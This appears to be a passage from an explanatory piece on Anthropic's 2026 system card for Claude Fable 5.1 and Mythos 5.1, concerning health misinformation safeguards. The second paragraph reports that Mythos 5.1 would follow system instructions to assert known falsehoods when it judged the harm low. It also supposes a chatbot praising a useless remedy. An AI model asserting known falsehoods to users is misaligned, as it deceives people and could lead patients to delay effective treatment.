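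Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on suicide, eating disorders, child safety and election integrity but none on health misinformation. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models. The safety instructions Anthropic gives the model on its own website improved its behaviour, so a company that builds a chatbot on the model without similar instructions may get less protection.

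The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system instruction to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. If a chatbot's hidden instructions told it to praise a useless but non-toxic remedy, the model might judge the harm to be low and comply, even though a patient who believed the praise could put off treatment that works.
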